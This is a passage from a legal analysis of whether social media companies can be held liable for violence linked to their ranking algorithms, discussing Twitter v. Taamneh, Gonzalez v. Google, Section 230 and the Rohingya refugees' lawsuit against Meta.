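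The main objection is that proportional liability pays almost nobody the right amount. The 300 victims whom the platform harmed receive less than a quarter of their losses, and the other 1,000 receive money from a company that did not harm them. A court applying the rule consistently would also have to reduce awards to victims who now recover in full, such as those with a relative risk of 2.1. The payment also depends heavily on the estimate. Moving from 40% to 70% changes who wins under the ordinary rule, whereas under the proportional rule it raises the bill by three quarters. The proportional rule is less arbitrary, but a large sum still depends on a few attacks.

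A company that owed something for every attack might also bury all discussion of refugees, as it might under the threat of prison. Limiting liability to the violence that a defective ranking system adds would reduce that incentive, but it requires the estimate that is missing. Where the evidence for a relative risk is good, proportional liability seems fairer than denying every claim. The evidence about feed ranking is not yet good enough, and it is unlikely to become so unless companies let researchers combine records of exposure with records of attacks.

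Market-share liability was designed for cases in which plaintiffs cannot identify the company whose product injured them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women alleged that they had developed cancer or other abnormalities because their mothers had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, but they could not discover which company had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed them to recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market, unless the manufacturer proved that it could not have supplied the pills.

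The rule would help if the same rumour had spread on several platforms and nobody knew where the killers had seen it. A victim would not lose merely because there are many possible defendants, and over many cases each company would pay roughly for the harm it did. But this works only if the products are about equally dangerous, as pills made to one formula are. A platform with few users may do more harm than a large one if its ranking system ranks calls to violence highly, so a platform's share of users or viewing time is a poor measure of risk.

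Market share also doesn't help victims in the German case prove that an attack would not have happened without a platform. Identifying the likely platform was easy, since Facebook had 95% of daily active users in the German social network market in 2018, according to a competition authority figure that Schwarz and colleagues cite. Under the NetzDG, the state could fine a company for failing to remove unlawful posts without proving that a post had led to an attack, but the fines went to the state rather than to the victims.

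## The Istanbul nightclub attack: aiding and abetting in Twitter v. Taamneh

American law gives some victims of terrorism a claim that does not depend on estimates of this kind. Under the Anti-Terrorism Act, US nationals can sue over an act of international terrorism and recover three times their losses. Since 2016 they have been able to sue those who aided and abetted the attack as well as those who committed it. An accomplice is liable for having helped, so a bereaved family need not show whether the attack would have happened anyway. They must show that the help was substantial and the helper culpable. In 2023 the US Supreme Court made this very hard to prove against a company that ranks everyone's posts by the same method.

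### The attack and the complaint

Shortly after midnight on 1 January 2017, Abdulkadir Masharipov entered the Reina nightclub in Istanbul and fired more than 120 rounds into a crowd of about 700 people. In seven minutes he killed 39 and injured 69. ISIS (Islamic State), which had trained him, claimed responsibility the next day. One of the dead was Nawras Alassaf, a Jordanian who had come to Istanbul with his wife to celebrate the New Year.

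Alassaf's relatives, who were US nationals, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, which owns YouTube. They alleged that ISIS had used the platforms for years with "little or no interference" (Christen, Berzon and Gould, *Gonzalez v. Google LLC*, 2021, the appeals ruling on this case and two others). The companies had learned of this from press coverage, complaints and congressional hearings. When people reported ISIS accounts, the companies sometimes decided they broke no rules, or removed some posts and left the accounts open.

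The family argued that the recommendation algorithms went beyond hosting. They matched ISIS material with the users most likely to be interested in it, which allegedly helped the group recruit, raise money and spread propaganda.

The family never alleged that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the nightclub attack, or even that Masharipov had ever used one. The case ended on a motion to dismiss, so no court determined what the algorithms had done for ISIS.

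### The burglar's partner

When Congress extended the Act to accomplices, it named a 1983 decision, *Halberstam v. Welch*, as the proper legal framework. Linda Hamilton lived with Bernard Welch while he carried out burglaries over several years. She handled the money, prepared letters of sale for the stolen goods, and falsified tax returns to hide the income. On 5 December 1980 Welch killed Michael Halberstam, a doctor, during a burglary. Hamilton was not there, but a federal appeals court in Washington held her liable for the death. It was enough that she knew Welch was committing some kind of property crime at night, because killing is a foreseeable risk of such crime.

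*Halberstam* requires three elements:

1. The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
2. The defendant was generally aware, while helping, of having a role in an illegal activity.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

A judge considers six factors when deciding whether the assistance was substantial. The table applies them to Hamilton and to the companies' conduct as the family described it.

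| Factor | Hamilton | The companies |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | Burglary, with an obvious risk of violence | Terrorism |
| Amount of help | Ran the business side of the burglaries | Accounts and recommendations open to everybody |
| Presence | Absent | Absent |
| Relation to the wrongdoer | Lived with him | Same as with a billion other users |
| State of mind | Knew he was acquiring goods illegally and acted to help | Knew ISIS was on the platforms but had no intent to support it |
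| Duration | Years | Years |

A simple tally does not favor the companies much more than it favors Hamilton. The appeals court let the claim proceed in June 2021. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the court relied on the allegation that the companies' services had been central to ISIS's growth over many years.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court that the lower court had misused the factors, which are meant to help answer a single question, whether the defendant consciously and culpably took part in the wrong so as to help it succeed. He accepted that the family had met the first two elements because ISIS had committed a wrong and the companies knew they were playing some role in its enterprise. The claim failed on the third element, mainly because the companies offered ISIS the same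 service as everyone else, dealt with it at arm's length and did not want it to succeed.

### Agnostic, passive and remote

Thomas treated the recommendation algorithms as part of the platforms' infrastructure. All content passed through them, and the parties had presented them as "agnostic as to the nature of the content". They matched any post with any user likely to view it, so they recommended ISIS's videos to sympathetic viewers in the same way that they recommended recipes to cooks.

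If ISIS received no special treatment, the companies' only acts were to build the platforms and set up the algorithms. After that, they "at most allegedly stood back and watched", according to a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The "Just Like Everyone Else" Test*. The family was therefore complaining about an omission, the companies' failure to remove ISIS. The family could not identify any legal duty requiring a communications company to cut off customers who used its service for crime.

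An omission can still amount to aiding and abetting, but proving it takes more evidence. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a claimant with weaker evidence of one needs stronger evidence of the other. Because the companies' assistance was passive and far removed from the attack, the family needed strong evidence that the companies were consciously trying to help with it, but had none.

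The claimants had also argued that the companies helped ISIS as an organisation. Thomas replied that a defendant must have aided the act of terrorism that injured the claimants, with two qualifications. First, a helper need not know every detail of the plan, and is also liable for other wrongs that were a foreseeable risk of the intended one. Second, a person's role in a criminal enterprise can be so "systemic and intentional" that it aids every act the enterprise commits, as Hamilton's did. The companies' role fell far short of that. If it had not, they would have been liable for every ISIS attack in the world.

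The complaint's most direct allegation of help was that Google had approved ISIS videos for advertising and shared the revenue with the people who posted them. But the family did not allege how much Google had paid, how many accounts it had approved or what the videos contained, and the Court would not assume that the payments were substantial.

### Whether running an algorithm is an act

The weakest part of the opinion is the claim that the companies were passive. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms "Passive Nonfeasance"?* objects that Thomas treated providing a platform as a one-time act. Companies operate, maintain and update their platforms, which would eventually stop working if the companies did nothing. The blog compares the platforms with life support machines. In *Barber v. Superior Court*, a California court reasoned that each pulse of a respirator is comparable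 to an injection a doctor gives by hand. By the same logic, each recommendation is a new act by the company, even though no employee makes it.

Facebook's repeated changes to its ranking weights support the blog's argument, because a company that keeps adjusting its formula is not standing back and watching. The family in the Istanbul case could not use this history. They sued in 2017, four years before Haugen disclosed the documents, and the justices considered only what the complaint alleged.

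"Agnostic" is also ambiguous. A formula with no term for ISIS is agnostic about who wrote a post, but it can still favour posts that provoke comments, as Facebook's 2018 weights did. Thomas described a system that matches posts with interests and did not discuss one that rewards particular reactions. A claimant today could allege that a company chose its weights knowing that they favoured hatred. This would make the company's conduct look active and strengthen the proof of knowledge. But the weights would benefit everyone who posts provocative content, and the claimant would still have to connect that benefit to a particular attack.

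The blog concedes that the companies would probably have won even if the Court had called their help active, because they seem not to have known of the attack and their help had too little connection to it. Whether such help counts as active or passive matters more for later cases. If automated ranking is an omission, a claimant may have to show that the company had a legal duty to act, and the company gains some protection merely by having software do what an employee might have done.

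The "passive" label could also harm the companies. According to Brookings' *The long reach of Taamneh*, Texas cited the ruling to defend a law that would force platforms to carry posts they want to remove, arguing that passive platforms have no constitutionally protected interest in editorial policies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the majority nevertheless reasoned that a platform's choices about which posts to present are protected expression. Companies that rely on that reasoning will find it awkward to describe their feeds as passive infrastructure in other cases.

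### Indifference and the telephone company

The family's best evidence of culpability was that the companies had carried on after repeated warnings. The statute refers to "knowingly providing substantial assistance", and a company that keeps serving a terrorist group after learning who it is does seem to assist it knowingly. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* accuses the justices of disregarding Congress's guidance by adopting *Halberstam*'s framework but not its "exact phrasings". Eugene Volokh, a law professor who thinks the ruling is correct, acknowledges that the statute could be read more broadly.

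The blog also contrasts the ruling with *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Court held that the crime of giving material support to a terrorist organisation covers even help with peaceful activities, because such help frees resources for violence and lends the group legitimacy. Although that offence is different and worded differently, it is odd that help too remote to make someone liable for damages might be enough to send them to prison.

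Thomas faulted the lower court partly because ISIS's benefit did not come from any culpable conduct "directed toward ISIS". That reasoning is close to the specific-direction requirement that led to Perišić's acquittal and that later tribunals rejected.

Defenders of the ruling reply that a broader rule would have no clear limit. Phone companies know that some customers arrange drug deals by phone, and conference calls may make those deals easier, but nobody considers the companies accomplices. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief supporting the platforms, argued that wider liability would lead them to remove lawful speech. The American Civil Liberties Union added that platforms already make such mistakes, for instance by confusing a post about a landmark mosque with one about a terrorist group.

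The phone comparison works well for hosting and messaging but less well for recommendations. No phone company looks for people who might be open to joining ISIS and offers to connect them with a recruiter. Even so, the defenders are right that general knowledge of misuse cannot be enough for liability, particularly under a statute that triples damages, because almost every large bank, email provider and phone company has that knowledge.

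Liability is better limited by requiring a close link between a company's conduct and the attack. That requirement protects the phone company, and it would protect a platform whose connection to a killing is as weak as in the Istanbul case. But a platform could still be liable if its system had repeatedly recommended ISIS's recruiters to the man who became the gunman and its staff had known what was happening. Justice Thomas also relied on the lack of a close link, and he could have dismissed the claim on that ground without calling the algorithms passive.

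### What a stronger complaint would contain

The Court said the result might be different if a platform deliberately promoted a particular terrorist group's content, or if a defendant sold something dangerous in suspicious circumstances. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), for example, a distributor mailed an illicit operation far more morphine than any normal customer would need. Thomas also cited a New Jersey newspaper that had printed job advertisements discriminating by sex. Volokh points out that the newspaper had created separate columns for men and women, so it had shaped the content as well as carried it.

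If a platform manager exempted ISIS's accounts from moderation because they brought in traffic, that would be special treatment, and a claim over an attack by people recruited through those accounts would have a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss. A claim should probably also go ahead if a platform's security staff read messages planning an attack on a named nightclub and neither told anyone nor closed the accounts. The Court said that even a legal duty would not turn "distant inaction" into aiding and abetting, but this inaction would not be distant. The staff's help would be passive, but they would know exactly what they were helping with, and strong knowledge can make up for weak assistance.

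The executive who keeps her feed unchanged after three massacres is a harder case. Suppose the militia is a designated terrorist group and one of its next victims is American. She knows roughly what will happen, which the managers in the Istanbul case did not. But her system treats the militia like any other user, and she has not singled out its posts. She would be at serious risk of conviction under the *Taylor* and *Šainović* rulings, but an American judge applying *Taamneh* might well dismiss a suit against her.

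Banks may be more exposed to liability than platforms because they know more about their customers. In 2021 another federal appeals court allowed Americans injured by Hezbollah rockets to sue a Lebanese bank for aiding and abetting, though that was before *Taamneh*.

A claimant who suspects special treatment also has trouble getting the evidence, which is in the company's files and normally becomes available only if the complaint survives a motion to dismiss. As Christen and colleagues noted, a complaint cannot make up for missing facts by promising that the files will supply them. Leaked documents therefore matter a great deal in these cases, because an outsider can see that a post reached millions of people but usually cannot see whether somebody at the company decided that it should.

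### The Paris case and the suits that failed on causation

On the same day, the Court disposed of *Gonzalez v. Google*, in which the link between the platform and the killers was somewhat stronger. Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American student, died when ISIS gunmen fired on a Paris café on 13 November 2015. Her family alleged that two of the twelve attackers had posted links to ISIS videos on YouTube, and that one of the café gunmen had appeared in a recruitment video the year before.

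The justices had taken the case to decide whether Section 230 protects recommendations. They left that question open in an unsigned three-page ruling, because most or all of the complaint seemed to fail under *Taamneh* or under parts of the lower court's decision that the family had not challenged. They sent the case back for the appeals court to reconsider (Howe, 2023, *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*). The Harvard Law Review criticises them for skipping the immunity question, which courts normally settle first. But their choice to consider liability first suggests that the family would probably have lost even without Section 230.

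Neither Supreme Court ruling decided whether the platforms had caused the deaths. Lower courts had considered causation in suits that accused the companies of directly breaking the law against material support. Such a claim requires that the victim's injury occurred "by reason of" the violation.

*Fields v. Twitter* (2018) concerned a gunman's killing of two American contractors at a police training centre in Jordan. The appeals court required "some direct relationship" between the injury and Twitter's conduct, so it was not enough that attacks were a foreseeable result of letting ISIS have accounts. The trial judge in the Istanbul case applied the same rule to the family's direct claim. He found that the family had only asserted, without support, that ISIS's use of social media had radicalised Masharipov, and they did not appeal that part of his decision.

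*Crosby v. Twitter* (2019) arose from the 2016 Pulse nightclub shooting in Orlando, Florida, in which Omar Mateen killed 49 people. The families argued that ISIS propaganda on the platforms had radicalised him. The appeals court found the connection between the companies and the shooting too remote for proximate cause. It also rejected the accomplice claim, because the Act covers accomplices only if a designated terrorist organisation "committed, planned, or authorized" the attack, and the complaint did not allege that ISIS had been involved.

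Relatives of people murdered in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015 lost because they did not meet the same condition. They had not plausibly alleged that ISIS planned or authorised the attack, although one of the two attackers declared loyalty to its leader on Facebook during the shooting and ISIS praised the pair two days later.

The accomplice claim is therefore hardest to bring for attacks in which a feed may have played a large part. What an algorithm showed a man who radicalised himself online may have strongly influenced him, but no organisation sent him. Masharipov's attack met the Act's condition because ISIS had trained him and ordered the attack, and those facts also explain his conduct far better than anything on a platform does.

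### Guns, pirated music and surveillance

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result in *Taamneh* but cautioned that its principles would not necessarily apply in other contexts. Two years later, the Court applied them in a case involving gun manufacturers.

Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they supplied dealers who illegally sold weapons to traffickers. A federal statute bars most suits against the industry but makes an exception for companies that knowingly break laws on gun sales, so Mexico argued that the manufacturers had aided and abetted the dealers. The Court unanimously rejected the suit in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer "is not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to make obey the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025).

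Kagan relied on *Taamneh* for the principle that a company does not aid and abet crime merely because it knows some people misuse its products, even if it could take steps to reduce the misuse. She gave little weight to Mexico's complaint that the manufacturers designed some guns to appeal to cartels, since law-abiding customers bought the same guns. Both points would help a platform, whose lawyers could argue that a safer ranking system was only a precaution it might have taken, and that ordinary users like an engaging feed too.

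Jackson's concurrence is more useful to claimants. She wrote that Mexico had not tied its case to particular violations or named the dealers responsible, according to *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025). A claimant who could name the accounts, the posts and the attacker would not have that problem.

The 2026 ruling in *Cox v. Sony* further weakens claims that rely on ignored warnings. Record labels had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were illegally downloading music. Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* reports that the manager in charge of compliance had told his team to "F the DMCA", the relevant copyright law. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. On 25 March 2026 the Court threw out the finding of liability. Thomas wrote for seven justices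 that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, which a claimant can prove by showing that it encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

These warnings were far more specific than those in the Istanbul case, and the company's contempt for them was on record. But *Cox* is a copyright decision, and a court might expect more care from a company whose users are killing people. Thomas also did not apply the aiding-and-abetting test. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox was not liable but would have still allowed aiding-and-abetting claims, citing *Taamneh* and the gun case, according to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*. The majority's copyright test is harder for plaintiffs to meet than the *Taamneh* test, because knowledge, however strong, cannot make up for weak evidence of intent.

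In *Cisco v. Doe*, the plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that allowed the Chinese government to identify and arrest them for their religious beliefs. Building a tool for a persecutor is much closer to special treatment than running a general feed is, but the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision did not depend on how culpable Cisco had been. The plaintiffs had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, an old law that foreigners had used to sue over human rights abuses abroad, and a 1991 statute about torture. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims* reports that the Court held, six to three, that judges may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute and, eight to one, that the torture statute does not cover aiding and abetting.

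The Anti-Terrorism Act still allows suits against accomplices, but only by US nationals and only over attacks by designated terrorist groups. Rohingya refugees are not US nationals, and Myanmar's army is not a designated group. After *Cisco*, foreign victims like them have little choice in American courts but to sue under state law, such as negligence and product liability, and argue that the company is responsible for its own careless conduct or defective design.

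## The Rohingya lawsuit in California: immunity decided before causation

On 6 December 2021, more than four years before *Cisco*, a Rohingya refugee using the name Jane Doe brought a similar case against Meta in a California state court, on behalf of herself and other Rohingya living in the United States. She asked for more than $150 billion, which exceeds Facebook's total revenue from 2011 to 2017. Judges have since ruled first that she sued too late and then that Section 230 protects Meta. Neither ruling depended on whether Facebook had contributed to the violence.

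### What the refugees alleged

Jane Doe was about 16 in 2012, when soldiers detained her father and tortured him for two weeks. From her home, she saw at least seven men and an elderly woman die when soldiers came to her village. Her family urged her to flee alone, so she left by boat and eventually reached the United States as a refugee. She sued on behalf of all Rohingya who had left Myanmar since June 2012 and were living in the United States as refugees or asylum seekers. This group included at least 10,000 people, so the sum she sought came to about $15 million each.

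The suit originally made two claims, negligence and strict product liability. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product does even if it took reasonable care. Jane Doe's *Class Action Complaint* (Balabanian and Fields, 2021) argued that Facebook's algorithms were defective because their dangers outweighed any benefits. It called the hatred and incitement that Facebook had helped spread "a substantial cause" of the genocide. That wording suits California's substantial factor test, but it does not remove the but-for question, because California courts usually do not count conduct as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

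The lawyers also prepared for the objection that the killers' own choices broke the causal chain. They argued that the persecution of the Rohingya was widely known before Facebook arrived and that people repeatedly warned the company afterwards, so it should have expected violence by soldiers and civilians. To show that precautions had been affordable, they pointed out that Facebook later hired 100 Burmese-speaking moderators and used their work to train software that detects hate speech.

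A second refugee, Jane Doe 2, joined the suit, and the two women added claims for negligent design and for aiding and abetting. On appeal they relied on three alleged defects:

1. Facebook rewarded people for extreme posts with likes, comments and shares, which encouraged them to write more.
2. Its ranking system amplified those posts.
3. Its tool for reporting harmful posts was only in English, so people could not report them in Burmese.

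The first two defects work together, as the soup recipe and the kidnapping rumour did earlier. But Facebook used much the same algorithm everywhere, so the women also had to explain why it had been so destructive in Myanmar. They alleged that people there were new to the internet and lacked a basic understanding of how to judge what they read online. Inexperience may well have made rumours more dangerous, but it explains the army's conduct less convincingly, since the army wrote much of the propaganda itself.

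### Two years to sue

Meta moved the case to a federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the first complaint for problems with its timing and substance. According to MediaPost's *Judge Dismisses Complaint Against Facebook Over Rohingya Genocide*, she wrote that she was not deciding "at this juncture" whether Section 230 applied. In January 2024 she permanently dismissed the amended complaint. California allows two years for a personal injury suit, and the two women's injuries dated from 2012 and 2017.

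The time limit for suing can start later if a victim could not reasonably have discovered the cause of her injury. Jane Doe could not read or write, and both women said they had learned of Facebook's role only in 2021. They appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard arguments about this rule on 4 December 2024. Courthouse News' *Meta faces appeal of $150 billion hate speech lawsuit* reports that Judge Marsha Berzon worried the women's argument had "no stopping point", and that Judge Ryan Nelson imagined similar claims arriving 50 years later. Meta's lawyer argued that anyone who knows she has suffered a wrong has a duty to investigate it. Judge William Fletcher doubted that a woman in a refugee camp really had to consult an American lawyer.

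The two-year time limit was a serious problem for the refugees. The UN mission had criticised Facebook publicly in 2018, and the company admitted that November that it had not done enough. Even if the limit had started running then, a suit in December 2021 would have been late. The women therefore needed a rule based on what they personally could have known, and such a rule might keep a company exposed to claims for decades.

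The three judges never decided the point. They asked for further briefs on Section 230 and upheld the dismissal on that ground instead. In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls this judicial activism, because the trial judge's ruling had not mentioned the statute. That seems too harsh, since appeals courts may uphold a decision for a reason the lower court did not give, and Meta had raised Section 230 in its answering brief. But Goldman is right that the refugees could win the argument about Section 230 and still lose the case, because the ruling on the time limit stands.

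### What Section 230 protects

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable as a publisher for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. A service that removed some bad posts therefore faced a greater legal risk than one that removed none. In response, Congress passed Section 230 the next year to let services moderate without that risk and to promote the growth of the internet.

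The Ninth Circuit applies the statute through a three-step test from *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009). A defendant is immune if:

1. it provides or uses an interactive computer service;
2. the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker;
3. the information at issue came from somebody else.

In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (Nelson and Berzon, 2026), decided on 28 April 2026, Judge Nelson wrote for all three judges that Meta met the test for immunity. Nobody disputed the first step of that test.

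At the second step, judges ask what the duty behind a claim would require the company to do, whatever the claim is called. The refugees alleged a duty to design a safe product. Nelson reasoned that Facebook could fulfil it only by changing how it promoted other people's posts, and under the court's precedents "matching users with content is publishing conduct". Rewards and amplification both depended on what the posts said, and he treated them as a single theory because reactions make a post more visible, which brings more reactions.

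The main precedent was *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), in which a mother sued a social network after her son died from drugs he had bought from another user. Before the purchase, the site had recommended groups to him and notified him of replies. The Ninth Circuit held that recommendations and notifications only help users communicate and are not content in themselves.

At the third step, a company loses its protection if it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com, a house-sharing site, lost part of its immunity in 2008 because it required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, answers that could be used to discriminate in housing. Facebook, by contrast, gave users blank text boxes and did not ask them for hateful content. Nelson considered its algorithm neutral because the refugees had not plausibly alleged that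 it treated posts about the Rohingya differently from other posts.

"Neutral" is as ambiguous here as "agnostic" was in the Istanbul case. The refugees alleged that Facebook knew from its own research that its formula favoured hateful posts. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, that knowledge makes no difference. Ranking a false accusation against the Rohingya first does not make it more false, so the ranking does not contribute to its illegality. The reasoning is consistent, but it leaves out the refugees' main complaint, which was how many people saw the accusation.

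At common law, a newspaper is liable as a publisher for defamation it prints, while a bookshop, as a distributor, is liable only if it knew or should have known what it was selling. The refugees argued that Meta was at least a distributor, in which case the years of warnings would have mattered because they bore on what Meta knew. Nelson replied that the Ninth Circuit had already extended the immunity to distributors.

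### The missing reporting tool

The third alleged defect might have survived if the refugees' lawyers had pursued it. Nelson held that a complaint about poor moderation is at the core of Section 230 immunity, because it blames the company for what it failed to remove. But in August 2025, in *Doe 1 v. Twitter*, the Ninth Circuit had allowed a claim about a defective reporting system. A company can make posts easier to report without having to monitor what people write, so such a claim need not treat the company as a publisher.

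The refugees' lawyers mentioned the English-only tool once in their opening brief. In their reply, they did not discuss how Section 230 affected it, even though Meta had raised the statute, and the judges held that the refugees had forfeited the argument. The lawyers were unlucky as well as careless, because the Twitter decision came eight months after the hearing in their case. The Ninth Circuit's *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), an unpublished ruling of 3 November, shows what the refugees may have lost. A woman suing over sex trafficking on Instagram argued that it had no adequate way to report traffickers, and the judges let that part of her suit continue. They noted that the Rohingya ruling did not help Meta, because the refugees had forfeited the point.

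However, a reporting claim would have been hard to prove. A Burmese reporting tool could have protected people only if Facebook staff had read the reports and removed the posts. Section 230 does not let a court require that, so the refugees would have had to show that Facebook would have done it voluntarily. Facebook's repeated refusals to remove the post that the UN mission's staff reported are evidence that it would not have.

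### The attempt to use Myanmar's law

The refugees also tried to avoid Section 230. They gave notice in the original complaint that if the statute conflicted with Burmese law, Burmese law should apply, because it gives social media companies no immunity for inciting violence. They wanted California law to govern the rest of the case. Federal courts hearing state-law claims normally follow the state's rules for choosing which jurisdiction's law applies. Under California's rules, courts compare how strong an interest each jurisdiction has in applying its own law.

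Nelson found the American interest clear and Myanmar's too weak. Nelson accepted that Myanmar had a real interest in protecting people from attacks, but thought its law did not express that interest clearly enough. The refugees' own legal expert conceded that he could find no Burmese case about a social media company. He relied on uncodified tort law and two statutes, one from 2004 on electronic signatures and data storage and one from 2013 on using telecommunications to threaten, defame or bully people. Both statutes covered those who abet an offence, but neither addressed platforms as publishers. Nelson's standard was difficult for the refugees to meet because they had to rely on the laws of the state that had persecuted them.

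The argument would probably have failed anyway. In a separate opinion, Nelson reasoned that because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, California cannot indirectly repeal Section 230 by choosing Myanmar's law. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Doe v. Meta and the Future of the Communications Decency Act* had made a similar objection soon after the suit began, arguing that the proper question was whether Section 230 covers events abroad, which the Ninth Circuit had already answered in *Gonzalez*. The immunity takes effect where a court applies it, so applying it in an American lawsuit about foreign violence is a domestic use of the statute.

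The full panel did not rule on the constitutional point. internetcases' *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument* observes that future plaintiffs could therefore try again. They would have a better chance with a country whose courts or legislature had clearly made platforms liable.

### How other courts have treated algorithms

When the refugees sued, most appeals courts that had considered the question had given recommendations full protection. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families argued that Facebook had recommended the group's posts and introduced its supporters to one another. The federal appeals court in New York rejected their claims. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann, dissenting in part, thought that a company that suggests friends, groups and events does more than publish what others have written, because it creates social networks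 and sends a message of its own.

*M.P. v. Meta* (2025) concerned Dylann Roof, a white supremacist who murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. The church's pastor was among the dead, and his daughter argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise Roof. The appeals court in Virginia held that Section 230 barred her claim because arranging material to attract readers is something publishers do. It also found that her complaint did not allege enough facts to connect Roof's use of Facebook with the murders, but no court had heard evidence on what the algorithm showed him.

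Courts have allowed product claims to proceed where the harm did not depend on anyone's post. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. The Ninth Circuit let the case go forward. The filter would have tempted people to drive fast whatever users posted, whereas in the Rohingya case, Facebook's ranking system would not have spread hatred without hateful posts.

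In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the appeals court in Philadelphia went further, holding that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230, which covers only information from others, did not apply. TikTok had recommended videos of a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves, to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided a few weeks earlier, in which the Supreme Court had treated a platform's choices about what to display as expression under the First Amendment.

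*Moody* does not clearly lead to that result. The case was not about Section 230, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett noted that the Court had not resolved whether an algorithm that only maximises engagement expresses anything. Goldman objects that selecting other people's work does not make it one's own. A newspaper's letters page reflects the editor's judgment, but readers still wrote the letters.

Anderson's approach could also create a problem for victims. If a recommendation is Meta's own speech, Meta can claim that the First Amendment protects it. American law protects even hateful speech unless it falls within a narrow exception, such as incitement to imminent violence. Victims who overcome the statutory immunity this way might face a constitutional defence that Congress cannot repeal.

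### The judges' doubts about their own ruling

All three judges in the Rohingya case thought the Ninth Circuit had interpreted Section 230 too broadly, but earlier decisions bound them. Without those decisions, Berzon, joined by Fletcher, would have held that the statute does not bar the refugees' claims. She accepted that deciding whether to publish, alter or withdraw a post is publishing. But she thought recommending a post is closer to the work of "a direct marketer, matchmaker, or recruiter", and that the recommendation is a separate message from the company. She agreed with *Anderson* and urged her colleagues to follow it.

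Goldman answers that promotion has always been central to publishing, because printing one item means putting it ahead of everything left out. He fears that Berzon's rule would leave Section 230 protecting only services that store files. His historical argument is convincing, since an editor who moves a story to the front page is plainly publishing it. But Section 230 is an exception to the ordinary rule that publishers are liable for what they print, and it covers only information that somebody else provided. Congress arguably did not mean to protect a company from responsibility for what it adds, such as a post's placement. A plaintiff who sued only over the placement would still have to separate its effect from that of the words, which investigators in Myanmar were unable to do.

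Nelson agreed that the court had gone too far but had less sympathy for the refugees. He would return to the old distinction between publishers and distributors, and he doubted that a product liability claim treats a company as a publisher at all. He also doubted that the claim would succeed, because the law traditionally defines a product as tangible property, which Facebook is not. Goldman finds it pointless to narrow an immunity to save claims that will fail anyway. That criticism has some force against the product liability claim, but the refugees had also alleged negligence, which does not require a product.

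Nelson thought this was the wrong case for changing the precedent. The refugees had based their complaint on an algorithm that Facebook introduced in 2009, which he considered primitive and not tailored to individual users. He preferred to wait for a case about a personalised algorithm, or an algorithm that promotes views the company favours.

His description of the facts is doubtful. Berzon pointed out that the refugees had also accused Facebook of recommending content based on users' interests and connecting people with similar ones. The 2009 date is also misleading, because most of the killing took place eight years later. A rule that removed protection only from platforms with a political message would also not address the danger in Myanmar. Facebook was accused of promoting whatever drew reactions, with little concern for the content, and nobody accused it of wanting people to hate the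 Rohingya.

### The request for a larger panel

In the Ninth Circuit, a group of 11 judges sitting "en banc" can overturn precedents that bind panels of three. The court voted against rehearing *Gonzalez* en banc in January 2022, over Judge Ronald Gould's dissent (Ninth Circuit, 2022). The refugees asked for an en banc rehearing of their own case in May 2026, arguing that a company should lose its immunity when it recommends "dangerous third-party content to susceptible users" (MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*). Meta opposed the request in June, saying that the court did not need to revisit its interpretation (Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

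*What's the future of the Communications Decency Act in the 9th Circuit?*, a post on the blog Part of the Appeal, tried to predict how an en banc court would vote. It classified ten of the 31 eligible judges as leaning towards a narrower immunity, six towards the present one, and 15 as unclear. Some of these classifications rest on a single vote in a different kind of case, and the post calls the result a rough coin flip.

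No decision on the request appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The court had apparently not granted it by 3 November, because the unpublished ruling of that date still cited the Rohingya decision, which a grant would normally have set aside. The judges also rejected the argument that *Moody* had overruled *Dyroff*. To show that *Dyroff* was still precedent, they quoted Berzon's complaint that the court kept reinforcing it.

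### Causation remains untested

No court has tested whether Facebook caused the two women's injuries. Because Nelson was ruling on a motion to dismiss, his description of hatred spreading on Facebook only summarised the complaint. He ended by saying the court could not hold Meta "responsible for the unfortunate realities of human nature", but he had not weighed human nature against the algorithm as causes of the violence.

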